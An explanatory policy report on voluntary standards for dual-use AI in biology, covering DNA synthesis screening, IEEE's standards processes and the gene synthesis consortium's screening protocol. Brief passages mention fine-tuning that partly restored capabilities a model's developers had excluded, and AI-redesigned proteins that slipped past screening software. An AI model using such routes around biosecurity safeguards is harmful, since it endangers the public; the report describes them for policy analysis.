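# Non-governmental standards for dual-use AI in the life sciences: how industry consortia shape norms

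## Dual-use AI in biology and the standards written outside government

Dual-use research and technology have beneficial uses but could also be used to cause serious harm. Much of modern biology is dual-use, as is the artificial intelligence (AI) that biologists now work with. Governments have written some of the rules meant to stop people from using that AI, and the made-to-order DNA that gives its designs physical form, to build a biological weapon. Companies, professional bodies and non-profit organisations have written many of the others, most of which are voluntary.

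Protein design is an ordinary example. Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells, and many medicines, including antibodies, are proteins that bind to a specific target in the body or on a virus. Researchers used to find such proteins by searching in nature. The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) reports that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American researchers took their first antibodies from the blood cells of some of the first people infected in North America. AI can now propose candidates. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites AlphaProteo, a design model whose proteins bound their targets 3 to 300 times more tightly than those from earlier methods.

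That skill is not specific to medicine. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (Wheeler, 2025) includes toxins among the skill's possible products, but notes that a toxin does not reproduce, so it behaves more like a chemical weapon than an epidemic. Experts disagree about whether anyone could design a pandemic virus. As of September 2026, Chan and colleagues knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. The closest result was a set of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria.

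### Two kinds of model

A general-purpose model is an AI model trained on broad data for many tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot. It can explain a paper, plan an experiment or diagnose a failed one. A biological AI model is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Its output is usually biological too, such as a predicted shape, a score for a mutation or a new sequence.

The difference between chatbots and biological design tools matters for anyone writing rules. A developer can train a chatbot to decline a request for help with a weapon, but a protein model receives only a sequence or a structure to work on, and Chan and colleagues conclude that safeguards for such models have to sit mostly outside the model. The evidence on risk also differs, since general-purpose models have been tested in controlled trials. In one that Chan and colleagues review, 153 people took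 on laboratory tasks related to virus work, and those with access to chatbots did not do significantly better than those without. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a weak guide to those on sale at the end of 2026. In another trial, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet, but every task was on a computer. In early 2025, Wheeler could find no public test of the misuse potential of biological design tools.

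The two kinds of model now also work together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps on a user's behalf, can operate biological AI tools through ordinary language. A chatbot's refusals therefore guard against misuse of a biological tool only when someone reaches it through the chatbot, not when an expert runs it directly.

### From a design file to a tube of DNA

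Suppose a researcher has a promising design for a protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA holds the instructions for assembling it, so software converts the design into a DNA sequence, which at this stage is a text file. The researcher sends the file to a provider, a company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA to order. The provider builds the molecule and ships it to the laboratory, where cells read the DNA and produce the protein. The researcher then tests whether the protein does what the model predicted. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points out that AI-generated designs are only predictions until they are tested.

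Rules can apply at several points along this path, starting with the developer's choice of training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers partly reversed the omission by training the model further, which recovered a modest ability in the excluded area, Chan and colleagues report. The National Academies warn that leaving out data on harmful agents could also make a model worse at tasks such as vaccine design.

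The developer then decides how to release the model. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, lets anyone run and alter a copy, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Managed access, which limits a tool to vetted users, often in tiers, lets the developer do both. Most biological AI tools are open-weight. An index that Chan and colleagues cite identified 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's summary of the report of that name, states that 23% of top tools have high misuse potential and that 61.5% of those are fully open source. On a base of 57, that is thirteen tools with high misuse potential, eight of them fully open source, which is a small number on which to base a policy. The summary's finding that only 3% of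 375 surveyed biological AI tools had any safeguards is harder to dismiss.

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also set rules for its use, by filtering requests and checking who is asking. Such filters block some legitimate users too. The developers of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, had planned to stop users of their online service from working on certain viral sequences. The National Academies report that vaccine researchers working on mpox were locked out and waited several weeks for permission.

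The last place for a check is the DNA order. In sequence screening, the provider checks the ordered DNA or RNA against known dangerous sequences before making it. In customer screening, it checks who is ordering and whether they have a legitimate use. A match with a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to harm, needs closer review. One large advantage of this check over the others is that it applies whichever model produced the design, and even if no model did. The National Academies call synthesis a "critical chokepoint" but also an imperfect one. Benchtop synthesisers can bypass the provider by making DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Researchers have also shown that screening software could miss some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, a gap that the software's makers then narrowed.

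AI developers, then, control the data, the release and much of the use, while DNA companies control the order.

### Why companies wrote the rules

American law reached only parts of this path before November 2026. Its reach matters beyond America because US buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, according to an estimate used in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties beyond the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Export controls and a criminal law on smallpox virus added a little coverage. No federal statute gives anyone broad authority over AI.

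The US health department issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010 and revised it in 2023. In 2024 the White House issued a framework telling institutions with federal research funding to buy only from providers that screen. Its first stage was due on 26 April 2025, but nine days later an executive order sent the whole framework back for revision. Its replacement, a national policy requiring federally funded buyers to use certified suppliers, came on 5 November 2026. Such conditions do not cover research without federal funding, which makes up about a quarter of the human pathogen research done in the United States, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* (2026).

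Companies had started much earlier. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins in 2002, when scientists in New York announced that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without any natural virus. Around the same time, Blue Heron Biotech, a gene synthesis company near Seattle, agreed to try software that compared its orders with the genomes of listed agents.

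In 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise smallpox virus without authorisation, with sentences from 25 years to life. The statute defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless relative used as the smallpox vaccine, and DNA makers worried that filling an innocent order could make them accessories to a felony. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a short fragment of the smallpox genome and had it delivered to a house in London. Scientists had helped to choose a fragment that posed as little hazard as possible, but the story was bad for the whole trade. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium, a group of organisations that agree on rules or tools among themselves under procedures they choose. Its founders wanted to reduce the chance of misuse and to lobby for well-defined regulation that would be in place before anything went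 wrong.

Officials were content to let the industry lead. Epstein and colleagues explain that a federal working group set up in 2007 preferred voluntary guidance to legislation because the government could update guidance as the science advanced and would not have to build a regulator to enforce it.

Industry's motives for supporting screening have been mixed from the beginning. Earlier in 2026, some members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the industry's main screening group, joined AI companies and researchers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Companies that already pay for screening have an interest in making their competitors pay too. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, warn that large incumbents can bear compliance costs more easily than small firms and stand to gain from a mandate. This is a reason to look closely at who drafts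 the rule, but a weak argument against screening.

AI developers have followed a similar course in less time. Several released recent models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic proposed that governments require developers like itself to test for catastrophic risks and answer to a public agency.

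### What makes a standard formal

People call almost any of these texts a standard, but the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines the word more narrowly in Circular A-119 (2016). Its definition covers rules for products and processes, test methods and terminology, and excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A scientists' pledge is therefore not a standard under this definition.

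A formal standard is a document adopted by a recognised standards body under published rules on participation, voting and appeal. OMB lists five attributes that such a process needs:

- openness, so that any interested party can take part on equal terms and see how the work proceeds;
- balance, so that a broad range of parties has a real say and no single interest dominates;
- due process, which includes notice of meetings, time to study drafts, access to other people's objections and a fair way to settle disputes;
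- an appeals process for complaints about procedure;
- consensus, meaning "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

The World Trade Organization uses a similar list. In 2000, its committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for international standards: openness, transparency, impartiality and consensus, relevance and effectiveness, coherence, and attention to developing countries. Weiss (2016) interprets that decision to mean that a standard is international because of the process used to develop it, not the name of the body that issued it.

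These principles are looser than they look. Balance has no generally accepted definition, and standards bodies apply it in sharply different ways, as Baron, Contreras and Larouche (2021), in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations*, found. But they have practical consequences. Federal agencies must use standards made this way in place of ones written by government, unless the law or practicality prevents it, so a formal standard has a route into public purchasing that a private protocol lacks. (Agencies may fall back on other texts where no suitable formal standard exists.)

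The procedure also matters under competition law, which treats some agreements between rivals as illegal regardless of their effect. A 2004 US statute exempts standards bodies from that automatic treatment if their procedures have the same five attributes. Contreras (2019) recounts that when a group that sets standards for testing antivirus software invoked the statute in a lawsuit, the Justice Department stepped in to argue that the group's status was still an open question of fact. Competing DNA sellers who agree to refuse certain orders have the same reason to care how they reached the agreement.

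Much of what industry has written about biological risk falls outside the formal category. The texts come in five kinds.

| Kind of text | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal standard | A document that a recognised standards body adopts under published rules | ISO 20688-2, an international standard for makers of synthetic DNA |
| Industry protocol | A procedure that member companies agree to follow | The IGSC's Harmonized Screening Protocol |
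| Signed pledge | A public promise by individuals or organisations about their own conduct | The protein designers' commitments of 2024 |
| Guidance paper | Advice on good practice, which readers may take or leave | The Frontier Model Forum's papers for AI developers |
| Shared tool or test set | Software or data that several organisations use to do or measure the same task | AI-redesigned protein sequences for testing screening software |

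A text of one kind can take on the role of another. A guidance paper may supply the wording for a formal standard, and a test set may determine in practice what a vague requirement for "adequate" screening means.

### Saying so and showing it

Most of these texts create soft norms, which are shared rules of conduct with no legal penalty for breaking them. A company that breaks one may still lose customers or be expelled from a consortium, and a funder may make compliance a condition of funding. These consequences depend on someone knowing whether the company follows the rule.

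The cheapest way to find out whether an organisation follows a rule is self-attestation, in which the organisation states that it complies and no outsider checks. Under the 2024 federal framework, providers declared that they met the requirements, and researchers looked for the declaration before ordering. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* supplied a sample attestation form and a list of the providers that had attested. Verification is a check by an outside party, and it ranges from a one-off test to inspection and formal certification.

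By mid-2025, more than one kind of organization was arguing against relying on attestation. In *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for independent assessments that test how screening performs under pressure. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), which is closer to the researchers who buy the DNA, proposed that federally funded buyers use only providers that had passed a third-party assessment of basic sequence screening. It proposed that this take effect by January 2026.

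The practical objection to moving so fast is that outside checks depend on reliable measurement. Mehta and Hopkins argue that without validated ways to measure what a screening tool detects, a mandate risks becoming a formality. They think reliable methods are now emerging for DNA screening, where an assessor can run known sequences through a tool and count how many it flags. AI models are harder to assess because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but failing to find one does not prove that the ability is absent. Chan and colleagues leave open whether anyone can reliably verify what a model can do.

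## IEEE's Industry Connections programme on AI and the life sciences

IEEE is a professional association for electrical and electronics engineers. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), publishes the standards behind Ethernet and Wi-Fi. In December 2020, IEEE SA approved a group called Responsible Innovation of AI and the Life Sciences. The group was to find out which norms and standards already covered AI in biology, and where the gaps were. IEEE closed it two years later. The group's web page links to no finished report, and there is no sign that a standard followed.

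The group could not have adopted a standard because it was an Industry Connections activity. These IEEE SA groups explore a subject and may propose standards for others to write. IEEE SA also runs a formal standards process, so the two can be compared without the usual differences between organisations.

### How an activity starts, runs and ends

An activity begins when companies or individuals want to work together on a technical subject. According to IEEE SA's *Groups*, this is often before they know what form the work should take. They fill in IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Activity Initiation Document (ICAID)*, stating their goal, related work by other bodies, who will benefit, what they will produce and by when, what funding they need, and who will take part from the outset.

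The form goes to the Industry Connections Committee, a panel of volunteers. Staff must schedule a review within 30 days of receiving a proposal, according to the April 2025 edition of the committee's operations manual (IEEE SA, 2023). The proposers may present it at the review. The committee then makes a recommendation to a governance board, which decides (in 2020, a body with another name did the board's job). The process can be quick, as with one proposal that was approved on 18 December 2020, the same day as the life-sciences group. Its final version was dated 10 November, 38 days earlier (IEEE SA, 2020).

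The committee seldom rejects a proposal. IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Approved Meeting Minutes* (2021) list four new proposals in June 2021, all approved unanimously. IEEE SA's minutes for that November show that the committee approved five more, with one abstention on one proposal. It approved another two in June 2023, according to IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Committee (ICCom) Minutes* (2023). Nobody voted against any of the eleven. Some filtering probably happens earlier, because staff help proposers with the form, and proposals can change during the process. One group applied in 2021 as the Autonomous Weapons Systems Advisory Group and became the Research Group on Issues of Autonomy and AI for Defense Systems. Still, approval mostly means that a subject falls within IEEE's scope, and it is a poor predictor of whether the group will complete any work.

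Proposers also choose whether individuals or organisations vote. In an individual-based activity, each person takes part as an expert and has one vote. In an entity-based activity, each member organisation, such as a company, university or government agency, has one vote however many people it sends. Under the model rules in IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Activity Policies and Procedures (entity)*, any organisation can join by emailing a request to the chair, though a group may add conditions. Members normally decide by consensus. If they vote, a simple majority of the votes cast settles most questions, but a public statement needs a supermajority of the whole membership, including absent members, which makes it hard for a few active companies to speak for everyone else.

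Rudi Schubert, who directs the programme, said in an interview with IEEE SA that "participants can do anything except standards". IEEE SA's *Welcome to the Industry Connections Program* lists the possible outputs of an activity as white papers, peer-reviewed guides, position papers, workshops, databases and proposals for standards.

IEEE SA gives every activity some free help. It assigns an adviser, helps the group write its rules and elect its officers, sets up an online workspace and a public web page, and announces major results. Secretarial services, technical writing and workshops cost extra, so the members of a group with no budget have to write the report themselves.

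The charter lasts two years, and the group can ask for an extension. The committee must review each activity at least once a year, based on a report from the chair. An activity that finishes its work may dissolve, become a permanent committee or join one of IEEE's technical societies, as a group on fibre-optic sensors did when it moved to the Photonics Society in 2021. The governance board can also terminate an activity, with or without a request from its chair. At its June 2023 meeting, the committee adopted a "sunset review" process for activities and recorded four terminations.

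### How IEEE makes a formal standard

Anyone who wants to turn an activity's ideas into an IEEE standard has to start again with a different document, the project authorization request, which sets out the proposed standard's scope and purpose and names the IEEE committee responsible for it. A reviewing committee examines the request, and the IEEE SA Standards Board approves it. IEEE SA (2020) lists requests that the board approved on 3 December 2020, fifteen days before the life-sciences group got its approval. They included projects on blockchain systems and on Ethernet networks inside aircraft.

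A working group then has up to four years to draft the text, and the board can extend this period. When the draft is ready, the responsible committee forms a ballot group, in which no category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the voters. This cap is how IEEE quantifies balance, one of the principles of formal standardisation.

At least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and at least 75% of those who vote yes or no must vote yes. Abstentions must also stay below 30% of the ballots returned. If 100 people join the group, 75 return ballots and 10 of those abstain, then 49 of the remaining 65 must vote yes. A draft can therefore pass with the support of 49 people out of 100, but the handling of objections makes approval harder. The drafters must respond to every comment. If they change the substance of the text, or if a voter who said no is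 still unsatisfied, the draft goes back to the whole group with the outstanding objections attached, and people may change their votes. Afterwards a review committee checks that the drafters followed the procedure, and the Standards Board gives final approval.

| | Industry Connections activity | Formal IEEE standard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Approval within weeks; a charter of two years, renewable | Usually several years from authorization to publication |
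| Openness | Open to newcomers under the group's rules; papers and disputes may stay private | Open working group; balanced ballot; a response to every comment |
| Authority | Reports, events and proposals | A text that buyers, regulators and contracts can cite |
| Cost | Basic support is free; writing and secretarial help cost extra | Voters must join IEEE SA or pay a fee for each ballot; drafting takes years of members' time |

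Industry Connections activities differ from IEEE's formal standards process less in how open they are to join than in how openly they handle disagreement. Joining an activity may take only an email. But participants may restrict the group's documents to members, IEEE staff and the overseeing committee, and under the manual no one may make an internal disagreement public without the committee's consent. In a formal ballot, voters see the objections in the ballot file. An outsider who reads a white paper from an activity may have no way to learn who disagreed with it, or why.

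Activities and formal standards differ even more in authority. IEEE SA requires every draft from an activity to carry a notice that nobody may use it to show compliance. A finished white paper can persuade people, but it lacks the standing that lets federal agencies use a formal standard instead of writing their own rule. IEEE's patent policy doesn't apply to activities because they write no standards, which makes taking part easier for a company and perhaps also less of a commitment.

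### What the life-sciences group planned

IEEE SA approved eight new activities on 18 December 2020, including Responsible Innovation of AI and the Life Sciences (IC20-027). The COVID-19 pandemic was in its first year, and less than three weeks earlier the AI company DeepMind had announced that AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. By late February 2021, IEEE's biomedical engineering society (EMBS) was advertising the group to its members in *Industry Connections Activities*.

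The group's web page, IEEE SA's *Responsible Innovation of AI and the Life Sciences*, gives its goal as "to strengthen IEEE Standards Association work on biosecurity and safety". Its subject matter is much broader than that suggests, and includes AI for diagnosis and treatment, the trade in genetic data, accidental and deliberate releases of pathogens, weapons aimed at particular groups of people, and surveillance that uses biological data. A seller of synthetic DNA and someone worried about the privacy of medical records could both have found their concerns in it, but would have wanted different standards.

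Between them, the five people named on the page knew a good deal about biological weapons, arms control and standards work. Filippa Lentzos studies biological threats at King's College London, and Nancy Connell is a microbiologist who works on biosecurity. Kobi Leins, described in Cambridge Blog's *Author* as a co-founder of the activity, has advised Standards Australia on international AI standards and been a fellow of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Anja Kaspersen had earlier directed the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Esko Brummel was the coordinator.

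The group sought a wider membership of medical practitioners and their associations, companies, "select" biotech communities, universities and research laboratories, governments and international organisations. IEEE SA's page has no membership list and no company names, so it is not evidence that a DNA provider or an AI developer ever joined. It also doesn't show whether individuals or organisations held the votes. The recommended minimum on the form is five initial participants for an individual-based activity and three for an entity-based one. Five named people would fit an individual-based activity, but that is a guess.

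The group planned four outcomes:

- a map of AI-based technologies in biology and health that bear on biosecurity;
- an overview of existing norms and related standards work;
- an analysis of the gaps in those norms and standards, with a plan to fill them;
- special sessions and workshops on developing new standards.

This order of work is sensible, because gaps can't be identified until what exists has been listed, and a workshop on new standards goes better with a list of gaps. It also meant that anything a company could act on would come last. None of the four outcomes was a rule about what a developer should test or whom a provider should refuse to serve. Even if everything had gone to plan, the group would have ended with a proposal, and years of drafting and balloting would have followed.

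### What became of it

Few public records of the work remain. In November 2021, eleven months in, the group's status report was on the committee's agenda, and Brummel and Connell attended the meeting as guests. The minutes link to the report but don't describe its contents. Another activity approved on the same day as the group, a steering committee for an IEEE energy standard, had not sent its report, and staff had to follow up with its chair.

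IEEE SA's notice *December 2022* (2022) lists the life-sciences group among four activities that the governance board terminated on 16 December 2022. It gives no reason.

The timing, though, suggests that the group's charter was not renewed, rather than that IEEE cut the project short. The board closed the group two days before the second anniversary of its approval, just as a two-year charter would have run out. The group was one of eight activities approved on the same day in 2020. On the day it closed the group, the board renewed four of the others and terminated two. The last, on smart cities, is on neither the renewal list nor the termination list. So closure after one term was fairly ordinary, and it does not show that anyone at IEEE had turned against the subject.

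IEEE also uses "terminated" for activities that succeeded. In June 2022, IEEE SA's *IEEE CAG Approvals* (2022) listed four activities under that heading and noted that two of them had "graduated". The December list has no such note for the life-sciences group or the other three activities, so the omission is only weak evidence that the group left its work unfinished.

The absence of the work itself is better evidence. The group's page has no links to a map of technologies, an overview of norms or a gap analysis, and no mention of a workshop or of a standards project that grew out of the group. All four planned outcomes are therefore unaccounted for, and nothing indicates that anyone submitted a project authorization request.

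Private drafts may exist, since members could keep their documents to themselves, but a map that stays in a private workspace cannot guide practice at a DNA company or an AI laboratory. Even the overseeing committee has had trouble seeing what activities produce. In November 2021, staff reminded the leaders of all activities to keep their minutes and work products available in case committee members asked for them. In December 2024, the committee was still asking for access to the online workspaces so it could read the minutes (IEEE SA, 2024).

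The group's web page still invites new participants and gives an address for joining, so a reader who hasn't seen the closure notice could reasonably assume the group is active. The group is missing from IEEE SA's *Current Industry Connections (IC) Activities*, a list that runs into 2024. IEEE SA's *Industry Connections Activities* in health and life sciences include eight groups, on subjects such as mental health, clinical trials and medical device security, but none on biosecurity. The most similar work is a plan for a factsheet that would tell doctors and nurses how an AI tool works.

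IEEE closed the group on 16 December 2022, sixteen days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The question of what a would-be attacker might learn from a general-purpose model occupied governments and AI companies for the next four years, but it had barely been raised when the group wrote its plan.

### The ethics initiative and the Ethernet group

Industry Connections activities can lead to standards, as one on an equally broad subject did. In 2016 IEEE SA started the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which brought together specialists in robotics, machine learning and related fields to identify the ethical questions in designing such systems. It published a long document of principles, *Ethically Aligned Design*.

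IEEE then opened formal projects to turn the principles into standards. Koene, Dowthwaite and Seth (2018), in *IEEE P7003 Standard for Algorithmic Bias Considerations*, describe the series as an effort to translate the document into practical guidance for industry. By the spring of 2018, eleven standards were in development. P7000 dealt with how to address ethical concerns while designing a system, P7001 with transparency, and P7003 with algorithmic bias. The P marks a project that has not yet become a standard, and IEEE dropped it from P7000 when it published that standard in 2021.

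The ethics work also led to other activities. One, on certifying the ethics of AI systems, graduated in June 2022 to IEEE's conformity assessment programme, which checks products against standards. Another built on the chapter of *Ethically Aligned Design* about virtual and augmented reality.

The ethics initiative differed most obviously from the life-sciences group in publishing something early. Principles are vague, but a working group can debate what a manufacturer would have to do to satisfy a sentence about transparency. The life-sciences group planned to begin by surveying other people's norms. A survey is useful but gives a drafting committee less to work with, and even the survey did not appear.

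New Ethernet Applications, an activity that dates from 2015, does broadly the same job as the life-sciences group's gap analysis. It assesses what data centres and office networks will need next, finds what IEEE's Ethernet standards do not yet cover, and builds agreement on proposals for new ones. The difference is that IEEE already has a working group, 802.3, that writes the Ethernet standards, so engineers who find a gap can take it straight there. The board renewed the activity in October 2022, two months before it closed the life-sciences group, according to IEEE SA's *October 2022* (2022). When the activity came up for renewal again in September 2024, a committee member moved that the next extension should be automatic, minutes from IEEE SA (2024) show.

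Even groups working in IEEE's core areas have closed, however. The steering committee that missed its progress report in 2021 existed to support a published IEEE standard, and the board terminated it on the same day as the life-sciences group. An activity on preparing standards for industrial AI, a subject central to IEEE's work, ended in June 2023. Some groups probably fail because volunteers get busy and nobody asks for a renewal. There is no published reason for the life-sciences group's closure, so the same may have happened there.

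Even so, the most telling difference seems to be that the group's analysis had no recipient. This would have mattered even if the group had met its deadlines, because somebody would have had to fill the gaps the analysis identified in the screening of DNA orders or in the safeguards on biological AI models. IEEE could have opened its own project, but it would have needed DNA companies and biologists to draft it and vote on it. The DNA companies had been writing their own screening rules, in their own consortium, for more than a decade.

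## The gene synthesis companies' shared screening protocol

In November 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and announced a common procedure for screening orders. Together they claimed about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The group now has more than 40 members, and its Harmonized Screening Protocol, now in its third version, is the closest thing the industry has to a shared set of rules. Only members have a say in what the protocol contains, and the only test of a company's screening that the IGSC is known to require takes place before the company joins.

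### Two codes in one month

The IGSC was the third group of its kind. The first was Blue Heron's 2006 consortium, which followed *The Guardian*'s purchase of smallpox DNA. The newspaper bought only 78 of the genome's roughly 185,000 letters, but it also reported that many companies screened orders only some of the time or not at all. The consortium worked with the FBI on a way for companies to report suspicious orders, which was ready in October 2007. According to *Double-Edged DNA* (Tucker, 2010), the consortium gradually became inactive because it depended on volunteers.

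Five German firms started the second group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB), in April 2007. At a workshop in Munich a year later, its members agreed not to compete on biosecurity, and by mid-2008 they were circulating a draft code of conduct. Under the code, software would compare each order with GenBank, the US government's public database of DNA sequences, and a human expert would determine the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before filling the order.

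Expert review was the expensive part of screening, and as the price of synthetic DNA fell, each order left less money to pay for it. In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 in California and GENEART in Germany, proposed screening orders without experts. Their software would check orders against a fixed list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update often, so nobody would have to work out what a closely matching sequence did. Critics replied that this was less effective than what many companies were already doing. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". By September the two companies had withdrawn the proposal.

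The US government proposed a third method, "best match", in draft guidance published that November. Companies would flag an order if its closest relative in GenBank was an organism or toxin on a federal control list. This is easy to automate, but it disregards dangerous organisms not on the list. Tucker reports that critics at a scientific workshop in January 2010 thought best match weaker than either industry code. One participant feared that companies keen on cheap screening would adopt it and force their competitors to follow. According to Epstein and colleagues, the government kept best match in its final guidance, and some people in the industry complained that it was a lower standard than the one they already met. The IGSC's members still kept human review in their own protocol.

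The IASB finished its code on 3 November 2009, at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) lists pharmaceutical companies, academics, law enforcement and US officials among those represented. Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards* reports that the code called for matches to be "assessed by a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert". Participants also debated whether a company should try to determine what an ordered gene does, and left the decision to each company. All five IASB members pledged to adopt the code, and Generay Biotech, a Shanghai company, soon joined them.

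GENEART and Blue Heron told Lok that their existing practices hardly differed from the code, but neither signed. "It is hard to get competing companies to agree on anything," said John Mulligan, Blue Heron's founder. About two weeks later, both companies joined DNA2.0, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in announcing the IGSC and a protocol of their own.

By then the disagreement was about who would be in control. The IASB code left technical details to a future group of experts, and Tucker explains that the companies that declined to sign did not want people unaccountable to them making those decisions. He found the code and the IGSC protocol "remarkably similar", but any firm could help draft the code, whereas a few of the largest suppliers had written the protocol in secret meetings. Smaller firms worried that they would have to follow rules they could not influence. The IASB's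 process better met the usual tests for a formal standard, such as openness and balance, though neither group was a recognised standards body.

The IASB also planned stricter verification. A company that followed its code would earn a seal to display on its website. The association intended to certify companies every year and hear complaints about them, and it was considering sending them fake orders to see whether they noticed. The IGSC's founding announcement contains no such scheme. The largest companies, which together held most of the market, had chosen the protocol with weaker verification, and it became the industry's main reference.

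### What the protocol asks of a provider

The founding announcement, IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, divides the protocol into five components. The first is sequence screening, in which a member compares every gene order in full with the IGSC's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one of the large public databanks, and also checks the proteins the DNA could encode. The shared database did not yet exist in 2009, so companies used their own. When the software finds a match, a human expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to a closer look at the customer, or rejects it. Tucker adds that members must reject an order that encodes an entire infectious virus or a working toxin on the US select agent list.

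Most matches are innocent, and the expert's job is largely to establish this. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory asked Blue Heron for 30% of the genome of Lujo virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever and had been discovered in Zambia the year before. The order was for two genes that code for proteins in the virus's coat, which suggested vaccine work, and Blue Heron filled it after a review. By 2010 the company's system had found many sequences from pathogens but no customer with malicious intent. It is unclear whether screening deterred such people or there were none to deter. Any safeguard against a very rare event is hard to judge for the same reason.

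The second component is customer screening. Every customer gives an institution, shipping address, country, telephone number and email address, and the company checks the customer's name against government lists of people and organisations it may not supply. For sequences from select agents or export-controlled organisms, the company also verifies the customer independently and asks what the DNA is for. Customer screening depends heavily on judgement, so two honest companies could reach different conclusions about the same small start-up.

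Members also keep their screening, customer and order records for at least eight years, so an investigator could trace a purchase long after delivery. Eight years is the time limit for prosecuting someone under the main US law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful purpose.

The fourth component covers refusal and reporting, and accounts differ on how binding it is. In the founding announcement, companies "reserve the right" to refuse an order and to notify the authorities. Tucker writes that if closer screening gives grounds for suspicion, the supplier must deny the order and tell the FBI or another police body. Reporting a customer is awkward for a business trusted with unpublished research, and Epstein and colleagues observe that companies are still working out how to balance reporting with that trust.

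The last component is a promise to obey the law on making, holding and shipping DNA. This adds no new duty, but it reminds members of their legal risk. The 2024 version notes that no law requires a company to screen, but that a company is liable if it supplies a controlled sequence to someone without authorisation.

The companies first revised the protocol in November 2017. By then the Regulated Pathogen Database was in use, and the new version required the IGSC to update it every year. The database drew on the US select agent list, other national lists and the list of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinates export controls. Members gained more freedom in how they searched for matches. They also agreed to a tighter limit on customers, supplying sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins only to bona fide government, university, non-profit and industrial laboratories.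 That appears to rule out hobbyists working at home, whose status was unresolved in 2010. The announcement, IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products* (2018), adds that members would sell to validated end users and not to distributors or resellers.

Shortly before that revision, *Options for Synthetic DNA Order Screening, Revisited* (DiEuliis, Carter and Gronvall, August 2017) noted that members were screening only the longer orders of double-stranded DNA. A smaller update in May 2020 recommended that they also screen pools, which are mixtures of many short strands.

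Version 3.0 followed in September 2024 and is more of a manual. It advises members on how to judge whether a customer is legitimate, such as by whether they seem knowledgeable and answer consistently, and says that providers need enough expertise to follow the customer's research. Members must keep the result of every sequence screen for at least eight years, while federal guidance requires three. They may sell DNA from regulated pathogens through a reseller if the end users are identified and their compliance is shown.

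Members wrote the 2024 version partly to align with new federal texts, and they had also described the 2017 version as a way to comply with federal guidance. The companies' wording has also shaped federal policy, and the "bona fide" condition in the 2017 protocol is one of the clearer cases. Epstein and colleagues point out that it reappeared in the 2023 federal guidance as a requirement for customers who want sequences of concern.

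Outsiders must rely mostly on a company's own description to learn how it applies the protocol. Elegen's *Biosecurity Screening*, for example, states that the company follows the protocol, sorts every sequence into IGSC risk levels through automated analysis and manual review, and verifies that each customer is a legitimate researcher. Such statements describe the checks a buyer can expect but don't show how well they work.

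### Joining the consortium

The IGSC started as a trade organisation and became a non-profit corporation in California in April 2015. Gene synthesis companies can be voting members, while smaller companies, non-profits and universities can be associate members, according to IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017). A small firm can take part but may not have a vote, which is close to what small firms had feared in 2009. In 2017 the consortium announced three new members, which were the Genome Foundry at the University of Edinburgh, its first academic member; the Korean company Bioneer; and a subsidiary of the Chinese genomics company BGI. BGI's arrival mattered because in 2010 most leading Chinese suppliers had endorsed neither industry code.

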